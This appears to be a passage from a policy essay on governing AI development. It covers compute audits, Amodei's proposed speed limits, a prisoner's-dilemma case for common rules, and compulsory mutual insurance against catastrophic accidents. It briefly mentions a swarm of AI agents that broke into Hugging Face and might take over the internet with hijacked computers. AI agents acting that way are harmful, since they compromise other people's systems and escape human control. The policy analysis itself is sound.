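Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme would work against a company determined to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even then, although nobody has tried this at a real company. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the audit could confirm a large fall, such as from 66 to 20 percent, because the true figure would be at most 26 percent. But it could not confirm that a company had met a 5 percent minimum for safety research, because the error would exceed the minimum. Such audits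 are therefore better suited to limiting capabilities research than to enforcing a small minimum for safety research.

Dean and Larsen would first put the reports under SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI, and later move them into companies' financial disclosures or a federal law, where a false figure could bring serious penalties. They expect chief executives who face that risk to check their staff's numbers carefully.

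### Why Anthropic wants rules for everyone

Some AI companies have asked for limits on themselves. Amodei (2026) argued in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk, though he had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

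Amodei wanted every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it, as Anthropic had promised to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He argued that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

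Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem that a common rule would solve. Suppose two laboratories can each spend another $1 billion on safety research. Each laboratory's research saves each of them $0.8 billion in expected accident losses, but a laboratory that spends the money alone falls behind and loses $2 billion in sales to its rival. The table shows the first laboratory's gain or loss.

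| First laboratory | Rival also spends more | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Spends more on safety | Gains $0.6 billion | Loses $2.2 billion |
| Doesn't | Gains $2.8 billion | No change |

The laboratory earns more by not spending, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither spends, although both would gain $0.6 billion if both did. A profit-seeking company in this position should welcome a law that forces both companies to spend.

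Companies' statements fit this account. Lawfare, a legal website, quotes a market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic's recent plans give a rough idea of how much a common rule matters. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). So Anthropic is willing to wait about four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too.

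Acting alone doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's prices are only weak evidence that shareholders didn't expect a heavy loss.

Critics see the same proposals as a way for leading companies to protect themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls Amodei's plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", since it would require rivals to adopt the tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their lead. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly criticizes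 Amodei's financial interest.

How much incumbents gain depends on the rule. A $50 million audit would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue 0.1 percent of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $100 million half. A requirement set as a percentage of compute is easier on small companies, but the requirement to use at least 70 percent of compute for customers would be very hard on a new laboratory that had no customers yet. It would also stop a company that was behind from using most of its chips to catch up. Covering only the few largest developers would avoid some of these problems but give companies a reason to stay just below the threshold.

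Competition law is another point of dispute. The *Lawfare* article argues that companies avoid working together on safety because they fear antitrust cases. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) treats the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse. A government could avoid much of this dispute by setting the limits itself, because the companies would then not need to agree on them.

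Karpf's most practical criticism is of Amodei's comparison between his outside evaluators and the government supervisors who work inside banks. Banks accept supervisors because the law requires them, and evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company's own staff earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. Compute audits would have the same weakness, so it matters that someone other than the company chooses the auditors and pays them well.

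### Insurance that pays for shared research

Rules about compute set how much safety research companies must do, although nobody knows the right amount. Compulsory insurance would instead charge companies for the danger they create, a little like the fines in Tsoy's model, and leave them and their insurer to decide which research is worth its cost.

Insurance usually makes people less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Cristian Trout argues that insurers can more than make up for this if they inspect customers, charge risky ones more, refuse to cover careless ones, or pay for safety research. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper.

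For example, a company with $5 billion of assets might have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $50 billion accident. It can lose at most its $5 billion, so the risk costs it an average of $50 million a year, and halving the risk saves it $25 million. If it must buy insurance for the full $50 billion, at a premium equal to the expected damage, it pays $500 million a year, and halving the risk saves it $250 million. If the insurer charges the same premium however the company behaves, halving the risk saves the company nothing.

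A leading laboratory worth $1 trillion could pay for a $50 billion accident itself, so this effect matters less for it. The larger benefit could come from sharing the cost of research. Suppose five such laboratories each have a 1 percent chance of a $50 billion accident and pay $500 million a year for cover. A research programme that costs $300 million a year would cut the risk by a fifth at every laboratory that used the results. Each laboratory would save only $100 million, so neither a single laboratory nor an insurer that covered just one would fund the programme alone. An insurer that covered all five would save $500 million in claims, so it would fund the research. Each laboratory's premium would fall by $100 million, which is more than its $60 million share of the cost.

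This turns a knowledge spillover into a saving for the organisation that pays for the research. It works only if the laboratories have to join, since otherwise one could leave and use the published results for free. Trout therefore recommends that governments require cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). He doesn't expect such an insurer to form by itself. He would also ban pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because the company would be paying itself.

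Trout would limit the requirement to catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customers, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. Customers already give companies good reasons to avoid small mistakes. A broad requirement could also attract competing insurers that underprice policies to win business, or that ask companies only to tick boxes.

Liability law limits what insurance can do, because the insurer pays only when a court would make the company pay. Trout prefers rules that hold a developer responsible whether or not it was at fault. Amodei wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under that rule, the mutual would have no financial reason to fund research against accidents that happen despite reasonable care, which could include most failures that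 nobody yet knows how to prevent.

The arrangement works least well for the biggest accidents, because the mutual's cover is capped. Suppose each accident would do $10 trillion of damage, but the cover stops at $50 billion. The research programme would then be worth an average of $100 billion a year to society but save the mutual only $500 million in claims, so the mutual would reject it if it cost $600 million. Raising the limit helps only if somebody can pay the larger claims, and Anthropic has warned its investors that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to. US law already makes nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident, but only up to a limit.

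Five laboratories also can't spread losses the way millions of drivers can. An accident at one of them might destroy confidence in all five just when the mutual needed their money. Premiums would be largely guesswork, because no record of past accidents can show how likely a large one is. If the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident is 1 percent, the fair premium is $500 million, but if it is 0.01 percent, the premium is $5 million.

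No insurer could pay claims after human extinction. But a mutual insurer collects premiums and research money before an accident, so it could still help reduce dangers too large for it to cover if the law made it charge members for them. Members would in effect pay a tax on estimated risk, and they would fight over every estimate.

### What governments had adopted by December 2026

No government appears to have required AI companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research, or to insure against catastrophes through a mutual insurer. Public audits of how companies divide their compute also seem to be only a proposal. The closest laws are about transparency. Amodei lists SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, all of which Anthropic supported, and thinks binding rules must now go further.

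On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The commitments are voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the commitments include internal and external audits and oversight by company boards, and that the White House is considering making them binding.

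Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider measures to control the pace of AI development. Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas. A speed limit would give safety researchers more time, but it would not oblige any company to hire more of them or give them more chips.
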